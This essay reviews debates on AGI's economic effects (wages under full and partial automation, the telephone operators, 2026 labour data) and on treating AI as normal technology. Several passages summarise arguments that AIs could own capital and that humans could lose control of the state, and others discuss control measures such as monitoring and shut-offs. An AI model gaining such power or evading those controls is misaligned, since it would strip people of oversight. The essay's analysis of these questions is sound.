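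From then on, wages depend on how much compute a worker saves. Say it takes 50 units of compute to replicate an hour of an accountant's work, and a unit of compute produces $2 of output elsewhere. The accountant can earn $100 an hour, because at any higher wage employers would use compute instead. When the economy has a thousand times as much compute, the accountant still earns $100 an hour. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise employers would automate their jobs too.

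The labour share in this economy can't exceed people's share of total computing capacity, where people are counted as the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, citing an estimate for early 2023. On these numbers, compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains, and the ceiling on the labour share would then still be 50%. The ceiling becomes negligible much later, as compute approaches the physical limit of perhaps 10^54 that Restrepo cites.

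Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce what they used to produce. If that were more than they earn in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must already earn at least that much.

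The argument concerns total wages, so particular workers can still lose. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, but a zone without AGI would need land and energy too, and would have to bid against data centres for them. In *Discussion*, their comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all. People now live with partial automation, and moving from that to full automation could leave them worse off. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

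Restrepo is mainly interested in the limit, but he finds that the path to it matters greatly to the people living through it. If compute is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and automation depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough automates a task all at once. Workers whose skills machines can't yet copy earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly. Thompson and colleagues suggest that if compute grows more slowly than expected, the path towards AGI may matter much more than a long-delayed final state.

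### Almost all tasks

These results assume that machines can eventually do everything. An economy could also approach full automation without ever reaching it, because some harder task always still needs a person. The labour share can differ completely between the two cases. Bond and Kremens, in a 2026 draft on asymptotically full automation, find that it can stay above zero in the second.

The reason is a race between two rates, which Korinek and Suh (2024) define precisely in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. The first is the rate at which machines take over tasks. The second is the rate at which the economy could grow through capital accumulation alone, which depends on the return to capital and people's willingness to save. Suppose σ is 0.5 and capital accumulation alone could sustain growth of 4% a year.

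If automation proceeds at 1% a year, wages and output both grow at 2%, and the labour share settles above zero. Fewer tasks remain for humans, but those tasks become scarcer relative to everything else, and the two effects balance. If automation proceeds at 3%, output grows at 4% and wages at 2%, so people get richer while the labour share shrinks towards zero. (The 2024 text gives a labour share of one for this case, apparently a slip for the capital share, since wages grow more slowly than output.) Above 4%, automation outpaces capital accumulation, and wages fall to a fixed level and stay there.

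Two economies could both approach 100% automation but end up with different labour shares because one approached it faster, so "nearly everything is automated" can describe more than one end state.

Workers also need unautomated sectors to move into. In *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) allow for some of these sectors to remain at any date, however distant. But if spending patterns stabilise as people get richer, there is too little demand for what those sectors make, and labour's share of income still falls towards zero. For labour to keep a share, people would have to spend a growing part of their money, as they get richer, on things made by human workers.

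### Goods that need a human

People might still pay for human work that machines can do, if part of what they want is the human. A robot that plays the violin perfectly still isn't a human violinist. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell (2026) calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and concedes that he and Patel should have questioned full automation instead of taking it at face value.

He starts with a simple model that goes against his own conclusion. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

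u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human performance. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human performance at most 1, so nobody in this economy cares very much about performers. Now hold L at one unit per person and let K grow. With one unit of machine-made goods, people spend 9% of their income on human performance. With five units they spend 52%, and with ten units they spend 99%. By then another machine-made good adds almost nothing, so its price has collapsed, while human performance is as scarce as ever. The oasis owners had the same problem.

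Trammell thinks standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they combine everything people buy into a single quantity called output. He still expects the labour share to fall towards zero.

Natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products are scarce too, and their owners could collect the money instead of human performers. Some machine-made goods also hold their value as they multiply. An army's usefulness depends on how much larger it is than the enemy's, so two rival countries might keep buying weapons indefinitely. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would never run out of uses for capital.

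Time is also scarce. Going to a concert takes up an evening, and as machine-made entertainment improves, people have better alternatives to give up. People already skip films they would mildly enjoy, even free ones, because they have something better to do.

Trammell's main argument is that people may not spend most of their extra income on human services such as concerts, because he expects intelligent machines to be very good at inventing new goods that people would rather have. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly all their extra income on singers. That prediction would have been wrong because people elsewhere invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, only Coca-Cola can sell its original drink, but the drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940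 to under a fifth today because rivals kept inventing other drinks.

It is hard to know how far the analogy with soda holds. A new drink replaces an old one by being better, but no improvement can make a machine human. Trammell partly accepts this, noting that people spend far more on watching humans play chess than on watching stronger programs. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson goes much further, expecting the demand for human work to create new kinds of jobs, as it did while farming's share of American workers fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later.

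Current figures support Trammell's view. Wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of GDP. Even if some nursing, teaching and childcare also counts as human-intrinsic, such work would have to grow enormously to replace the wages that automation removes. Even then, if most of the money went to a few stars, the labour share could stay high while typical wages became a tiny part of the economy.

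### Property law in a world without human work

Other critics think Trammell and Patel didn't take their end state far enough. In their essay, machines can do everything people can, yet people still own them, courts still enforce that ownership, and governments can still tax it. Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI would become so capable and still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He thinks it is more realistic that people would lose control.

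Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but lists several premises that the essay leaves unstated. Humans have to survive, hold most of the capital, and manage it sensibly while surrounded by minds much better than theirs. Private property has to last indefinitely, even for claims to whole galaxies. He is particularly struck that the essay considers charitable trusts, but not AIs, as future owners of capital. If AIs can own property, he expects them to invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it. If they can't, he doubts that an economy run by AIs could function well.

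*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026), makes the criticism more general and names Trammell's essay as an example. He argues that economists tend to change a few numbers in their models but keep a structure that comes from a world of people. A property right is often a row in a database, and it means something only because a state is willing and able to enforce it. The division between capital and labour works because tractors don't make decisions and nobody can copy a farmer. AIs could be owned like tractors, learn like farmers and multiply faster than either. Economists also usually take people's preferences as given, but an advanced AI might be able to shape them as easily as a parent shapes a five-year-old's.

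Kulveit illustrates the danger with ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right and each able to overturn the result if wrong. The chance that all ten hold is only 0.6%. Séb Krier, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a similar worry about compounding assumptions. But the 0.6% figure requires the assumptions to be independent, which they probably aren't. Property law, elections and human ownership, for example, all become more likely to survive if people keep reliable control of AI. If the ten assumptions were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be 60%.

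Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows from Piketty's model in an automated world. They also discuss whether democracy could survive once workers lose their economic importance. They answer that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that many people may keep that ability. Kulveit replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the human share of useful violence would go to zero along with the human share of capital, and that humans would then lose control of the state.

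This dispute has little effect on the prediction about wages, because the labour share goes to zero even if AIs come to own the capital. The prediction about ownership and the advice based on it are much less secure. Someone who follows Trammell's advice and starts buying shares early will own part of the automated economy only if whoever controls that economy still honours the shares.

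## The case for planning for partial automation

Models of full automation describe who gets the income once machines do the work. Kinder's 2026 essay *The Messy Middle* is about the period before that, when most people still have jobs. Her Reality 1 is today's economy, where AI is everywhere but the job market as a whole is mostly intact, and her Reality 3 is the world of abundance after AGI. She thinks people in Silicon Valley tend to reason as if the first led straight to the third, so that any policy for the years between would be premature or soon unnecessary. She instead expects a long Reality 2, in which a minority of workers lose good jobs and the rest keep working.

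### The airport and the office

Kinder bases her view that Reality 3 is far off mainly on the example of an airport, where staff fly planes, load bags, screen passengers, push wheelchairs, cook, and unclog toilets. She guesses that some of these jobs will disappear in five or ten years, but probably not most. The work is physical, unusual situations come up constantly, and people want to deal with a person when something has gone wrong. The same is true of hospitals, schools and building sites.

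This is a thought experiment, and faster progress in robotics would weaken it. Kinder accepts that she could be wrong, but puts the burden of proof on people who expect full automation within a decade. The example still shows that full automation would require robots to master many unrelated jobs, and that it would not be complete until they could do the hardest one.

Office work is different, because AI is best at what people do at a computer. In a June 2026 Platformer interview, *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, Kinder says that anyone who could do their job locked in a closet with a computer will probably be in trouble eventually. These are some of the best-paid jobs in the economy, and they have grown for fifty years. Computers took over a legal secretary's typing but made the lawyer more productive and more in demand. Kinder worries that AI could do the lawyer's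 thinking as well. A law firm might keep its partners and stop hiring most of the juniors who would have succeeded them. She acknowledges that cheaper legal work might instead create enough new demand to keep the juniors busy, and thinks only evidence can settle the question.

Specialised workers who are laid off can lose most of their income. Kinder describes a laid-off semiconductor engineer in his sixties who went from earning about $200,000 a year to between $30,000 and $40,000 driving for Uber. His unemployment benefits ran out after six months. AI didn't cause his layoff, but he may lose his driving work to driverless cars.

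Her historical comparison is American manufacturing, which by her calculation lost about 8 million jobs over three decades while the economy added more than five times as many. Many factory towns never recovered, despite the healthy national totals.

### Why a universal payment suits a different economy

During the COVID pandemic, office workers could stay safely at home while nurses, grocery clerks and delivery drivers had to go in. Kinder points out that office jobs are now the most exposed to automation, while many of the essential jobs are the least exposed. So in Reality 2, the economy still depends on tens of millions of people who do hard work for modest pay.

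She therefore rejects universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, as the answer for this period. If the payment is too small to replace a consultant's salary, the displaced consultant is still ruined and angry. If it is large enough, she asks why anyone would clean hospital floors.

The second half of this dilemma needs more support. A hospital cleaner would get the payment whether or not she worked, so she could keep her job and have both incomes. Some people would quit and employers would have to pay more, as Kinder says, but it isn't obvious that hospitals would run out of cleaners. A simpler objection is that paying $150,000 a year to each of roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $40 trillion, more than the country produces. Neither problem has to arise in Reality 3, where output could be many times larger and hospitals wouldn't need human cleaners.

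For Reality 2, Kinder wants help that goes to the people who lose out. She told Platformer about several ideas:

- A workforce reinvestment fund. Industries that cut young workers would pay into it, and employers would get money back only by offering white-collar apprenticeships.
- Wage insurance for older workers, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job.
- Public creation of good jobs, if the market stops producing enough of them.

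She has less faith in retraining, which did badly when the factories closed. Learning a trade works for some people, but if every displaced lawyer tried to become a plumber, there would not be enough instructors to train them or enough work for them afterward.

Targeted help has a fairness problem of its own. Wage insurance that covered half of the engineer's loss would pay him about $80,000 a year on top of his Uber earnings, which is more than many full-time essential workers make. Kinder doubts that voters would tolerate permanent cheques for software engineers who do no work, and they might object to wage insurance too. A low cap on the payments would fix the fairness problem but leave the engineer with most of his loss.

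### Wages that rise and then collapse

Kinder's argument is informal. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models the same period mathematically, with surprising results for wages.

The model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding figures is near the bottom, and walking over uneven ground is much higher, although people find it easy. A frontier of automation moves steadily up the ranking. Machines or people can do any task below it, but only people can do those above it. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the economy needs all of them.

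Automation then affects wages in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of work that only people can do. It also pushes workers out of automated tasks and into the shrinking number that people still do, which lowers what each can earn. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second later.

A simple case makes this concrete. Take one unit of labour, K units of capital, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. If m is the share of tasks that machines can do, then

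output = 1 / [m²/K + (1 − m)²]

wage = [output × (1 − m)]²

These formulas hold until m reaches K/(K + 1). Beyond that point there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, so some of them work alongside machines, and each earns only what a unit of capital earns. With ten units of capital:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
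| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Wages more than quadruple, then lose almost 80% of their value as automation goes from 70% to 91% of tasks. They reach their lowest point while 9% of tasks still need a person. The final wage is the same as with no automation, which fits Restrepo's result that workers as a group would not end up poorer than in a world without AGI. But anyone who had been working at the peak would still earn far less than before.

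The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. In the full model, people also save and build more machines, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. Korinek and Suh simulate several cases from a starting point of about 61% of tasks automated and a labour share of 66%. If machines take over the remaining tasks within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. With these starting values, the wage falls to a little over a third of its initial level in both cases.

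In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse here too, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

So wages during partial automation and wages under full automation can't be inferred from each other. In the table, someone who extrapolated from the first 60% of automation would predict rising wages and soon be badly wrong. Someone who reasoned from full automation would get the final wage right but miss both the peak and the timing of the collapse. Even a collapse would be hard to interpret while it was happening. After five years, workers in both the fast AGI scenario and the long-tail scenario would have seen their pay crash, but only those in the second would see it recover, because the scenarios differ in the tasks that automation has not yet reached.

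Wages keep growing, rather than rising and then falling, if automation is slow enough and never quite complete. But that result is also fragile. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of income goes to the owners of something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even if machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year.

The main simulations also leave out much of what worries Kinder. They have one kind of worker, who always has a job and moves freely between tasks. A real case better shows what happens to people who can't move so easily.

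### The telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began introducing dial phones, which let callers connect their own calls. Feigenbaum and Gross studied what happened to the operators and to the young women who would have taken the job after them in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024).

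Feigenbaum and Gross's method relies on AT&T having converted the network one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. Comparing cities that had switched with cities that hadn't helps separate the effect of dial from whatever else was changing across the country. They dated the conversions from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, 261 of which converted by 1940. Women often changed their names when they married, so they used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same women in successive censuses.

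After a city converted, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Women who already had the job were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, or roughly a third fewer than would otherwise have stayed. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The ones who did work were in occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected. A 1933 government report on 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had jobs a year later, though many had been unemployed first and now earned less.

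Women who entered the job market later did much better. Dial eliminated about 2% of jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired. Turnover was high, so this may have taken away a first job for 10 to 15% of the largest cohorts. Yet their employment rate didn't fall, as they became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that wages in general had dropped. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The adjustment went worse in manufacturing cities and in places that the Great Depression had hit hard.

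This history supports Kinder's view of who loses from automation, since the local economy recovered but many of the older operators didn't. It gives less support to her fear that good replacement jobs won't appear, because for the next generation they did. However, dial switching automated one occupation and didn't affect typing, while AI could affect typing, bookkeeping and legal research at once. The operators' jobs also disappeared slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that mechanical switching existed in the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to finish automating this one function because almost everything else in the business depended on it.

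### How narrow is the window?

In June 2026 Patel discussed Kinder's scenario with Trammell and with Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. He asked whether AI could put many people out of work without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thought it possible, but only within "a pretty narrow window". Technology that could automate so many jobs would probably also make the economy grow very fast, unless it cost only slightly less than the people it replaced.

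Suppose ten million workers lose jobs that pay $100,000 and find others that pay $50,000, so together they lose $500 billion a year. If AI does their old work for 95% of what they cost, employers save $50 billion, a tenth of what the workers lost. If it does the work for 10%, employers save $900 billion and could in principle repay the workers in full with $400 billion left over. In this example, the savings equal the losses when AI costs half as much as the workers. The range above that, where employers save less than workers lose, isn't especially narrow, but AI would pass through it quickly if the cost of doing a given job kept falling.

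Patel adds that AI would have to automate office occupations one by one, which he finds unlikely because a system able to replace every software engineer could probably do much of an accountant's work too. Broader automation would bring larger savings, but it would also put more people out of work at once and leave them fewer office jobs to move to, so Patel's point supports the objection less than it might seem.

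Korinek and Suh's model supports Patel and Trammell's view that there would be enough money to compensate workers. In the table above, wages fall by 3.7 units between 70% and 91% automation, while income from capital rises by 7.5. Capital owners could make up the workers' entire loss and still keep half of their own gain.

Kinder, though, mostly doubts that they would. She points out that the United States has recently cut health coverage and food assistance for poor people while richer than ever. Manufacturing workers also lost their jobs while the economy was growing. The narrow-window argument is a useful answer to anyone who thinks the money won't exist, because it shows that a country could probably afford to look after displaced workers, but it doesn't show that the country would do so.

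Imas similarly replies that his and Trammell's models contain no politics, and that even a rise of two or three points in unemployment becomes a national emergency if it happens fast. Governments can then act quickly, as they did in the pandemic. He thinks one of the worst cases is a slow "drip", in which people move a few at a time into lower-paid jobs and no single moment forces a response.

His example is the telephone operators, who he says were "mostly underemployed" after losing their jobs. This overstates the findings, since only about a tenth of the displaced women who kept working were in a lower-paying job a decade later. But the case fits his point about politics, because the jobs in any one town vanished almost overnight even though the national losses were spread over decades.

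If Imas is right, slowing displacement, as Kinder wants to do, would give workers more time to adjust but would also give politicians less reason to help them. Patel even wonders whether a faster takeoff would be better for redistribution. Kinder expects a loud response at any pace, because displaced professionals are the neighbours, relatives and donors of lawmakers. That seems plausible for a wave of layoffs, but less so for graduates who are never hired.

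### Young workers and the 2026 labour market

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who aren't hired. Little effect is visible across the whole workforce. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, finds that between 2022 and early 2026 unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. A 2026 review from Brookings finds that the mix of occupations has recently changed about as fast as it did after the arrival of commercial computers and the internet.

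Some industries exposed to AI have even grown. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, an economist describes his comparison of the same industries across different states. Where an industry's exposure was one standard deviation higher, its output was about 7% higher and its employment about 4% higher.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes at each firm. Older workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of assisting with it. *The Bottom Rung* also cites a study of 62 million workers' résumés, which found that firms adopting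 AI employed fewer juniors because they had stopped hiring them, not because they had dismissed many.

It is less clear that AI caused the decline. Hiring in exposed occupations started to fall in 2022, after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and before the release of ChatGPT. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. SIEPR finds an AI effect more believable then because the models were much better.

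Remote work is another possible cause. One study found that the apparent effect of AI on early-career hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work. *The Bottom Rung* replies that the study measured remote work at each firm but AI exposure only roughly, by occupation, and that when two causes overlap, regressions tend to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. This is a good reason to distrust the study's conclusion, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible.

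Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Recent graduates used to be less likely to be unemployed than the average worker and are now about a third more likely. Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant further rise in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. The result held when they included people who were no longer counted as unemployed but still wanted a job.

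These findings can all be true at once. Graduate unemployment can stay high without rising again, and young people who can't get into exposed occupations may take other jobs, as the later generation of telephone operators did. If the exposed occupations employed a fifth of young workers, a 16% fall in that employment would remove about 3% of all young workers' jobs. Unemployment would rise by much less than that if most of those affected found other work.

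Evidence of an effect has since grown stronger. In late November, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be affecting the labour market through slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) quotes the Goldman Sachs strategist Sarah Dong, who finds the impact "increasingly visible in recent months", mainly in a few fields such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. Companies have attributed 208,000 job cuts to AI since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026. These numbers are small in a country where employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. They are also a poor measure of AI's effect, because executives may prefer blaming AI to admitting that they hired too many people, and because the numbers exclude people who were never hired.

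So far, the losses have been in office work, as Kinder expected, but they have fallen on people at the start of their careers. Among telephone operators, they fell on established workers. If the current pattern lasts, her apprenticeship fund is more urgent than wage insurance for older workers.

Numbers this small are weak evidence about the next decade. In Korinek and Suh's model, people would see a healthy job market both on a path where wages rise forever and a few years before a collapse. Kinder's case for better unemployment insurance doesn't depend on knowing which path the country is on, because benefits that stop after six months have already failed the engineer who drove her to Menlo Park.

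## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kinder, look for policies that don't depend on an accurate forecast, but they consider AI risk as a whole. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to change society as those technologies did, over decades and through existing institutions, and they think people can and should keep it under control as a tool. Part of this is a forecast and part is advice, and someone could accept either without the other.

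### Why effects lag behind capabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor break "AI progress" into four steps that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which can require new laws and new ways of organising work.

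Reorganising work around a new technology is usually the slowest step in adopting it. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners had replaced their steam engines with electric power and gained little. The gains came once they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

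In high-stakes work, safety concerns slow adoption further. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having spotted the problem. Learning from experience is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because they have to learn on real roads.

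A sudden jump in what AI can do therefore needn't cause a sudden jump in its effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. This is consistent, but it means news about capabilities hardly tests the theory. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, also objects that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

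### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is a poor starting point for policy, partly because they doubt the concept makes sense. They don't think anyone can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence, and they think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable.

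Narayanan and Kapoor think AI working alone should be compared with people working with AI. They expect AI to greatly outperform people only in a few tasks, such as chess, where speed is decisive. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think good human teams already forecast nearly as accurately as chance allows.

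Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable enough AI to gain power, so they worry about its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capability from turning into power, using methods that include audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the cybersecurity rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

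However, power and intelligence are hard to separate. Persuading people, finding security flaws and planning ahead are all ways of gaining power, and an AI could be good at all of them. The argument therefore depends heavily on the prediction that AI won't become much better than people at these things.

### Restrictions and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on risks they call speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already determined, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold and more observation won't remove it. They consider a disaster caused by misaligned AI to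 be a speculative risk, like the asteroid.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust the probabilities that people assign to an AI catastrophe. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck, but nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use them to justify drastic restrictions, especially restrictions on freedom that reasonable people could reject.

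The proposed restrictions are mostly forms of nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. They include licences, export controls and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. If superintelligence is coming, nonproliferation is appealing because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. If it isn't, the policy concentrates power in a few companies and leaves many applications dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw affects them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that planned for the wrong end state could therefore make the actual risks worse.

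Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand shocks and recover from them. Building it includes protecting the free press, developing technical expertise in government, shielding whistleblowers and helping defenders use AI to find security flaws. Most of these measures would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. The exceptions they acknowledge are releasing models openly and spreading regulation among several agencies, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead with these cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is easier with regulation than with open models, since a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

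### What they changed in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but not of danger, because AI can develop harmful abilities that even its developers don't foresee. Their reply the same month, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, treated jobs and danger separately. Slow diffusion protects workers but not potential victims of misuse, because an attacker can misuse a model without first reorganising a company. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

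The original essay stressed that better tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. The 2026 essay keeps this argument but concedes that AI might upset the balance for a time, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The main precedent is encouraging. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a scale no person could match, yet they came to be used mainly for defence because defenders had better access to their own systems.

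Narayanan and Kapoor also now explain which government actions they consider "extraordinary". An action counts as more extraordinary if it responds to harms that haven't happened, burdens people who didn't cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard they have little objection to voluntary testing before release, and they call export controls on chips modest. They object to relying on restrictions mainly on practical grounds, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A restriction therefore gains a few months, which they think governments should use to build defences.

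They admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily. This explains why governments neglect resilience, but it is also a weakness in the proposal, because even a policy that would help in every possible future has to be carried out.

Narayanan has changed his view more on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. In 2025 he and Kapoor said that their framework would still hold if this happened, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they would then be more likely to be wrong. They also thought the field was nowhere close to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as a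 possible cause. He now thinks some form of it is achievable in the lab. He still doesn't expect it to lead automatically to superintelligence or sudden mass unemployment, because the main obstacles lie outside the lab. A new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

### Adoption and the limits on progress

The AI Futures Project had already criticised the framework in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thinks this would make most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe irrelevant. It disputes six of their claims, the first being that advanced AI will spread slowly.

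The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users when they analyse adoption. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can consult ChatGPT today, and in one study 76% of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures often count routine uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The AI Futures Project's stronger argument is that its scenario needs only three early adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

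Evidence from 2026 supports each side, but for different groups of users. Derek Thompson found that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Adoption has been much faster inside the AI companies. *Monday AI Radar 12* summarises an argument by the policy writer Dean Ball that the leading American labs have begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would do little to stop an intelligence explosion that starts inside a lab.

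The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If driverless cars took twenty years, that may be because AI learns less from each example, which researchers could improve. One commenter on the reply, who has taught people to ride motorcycles, doubts that this fully explains the difference. Learners steer correctly without being able to say how, perhaps because evolution had already given them most of the skill. The AI Futures Project also denies that its forecast needs any sudden leap, arguing that progress can be continuous and still very steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

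The 2026 evidence supports the AI Futures Project's view of how fast AI methods improve, but doesn't yet show that AI can run the whole research process. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026) writes that we might soon be able to build a system that can develop its own successor. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he has an unusually good view of the work and a commercial interest in it. Narayanan reports that over about two years, agents' accuracy rose dramatically while their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and noticing their own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. In August he and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

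Narayanan argues that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do in creative research. Mathematics partly fits this explanation, since proofs can be checked. But in July he treated AI's successes in mathematics as a few exceptions in narrow domains. AI has since solved some of the subject's most famous open problems, so these successes no longer look like a minor exception.

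### Superintelligence and control

The AI Futures Project answers the doubts about superintelligence with a joke paper that uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. Whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human depends on the measure, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

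Superintelligence seems to be a usable concept. The Google DeepMind report's definition, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts, is demanding but clear enough to test. A clear definition doesn't show that anything will meet it, but the AI Futures Project sees no reason why ability should stop at the human level. An observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but trained amateurs, and then teams of them using software, have since done better.

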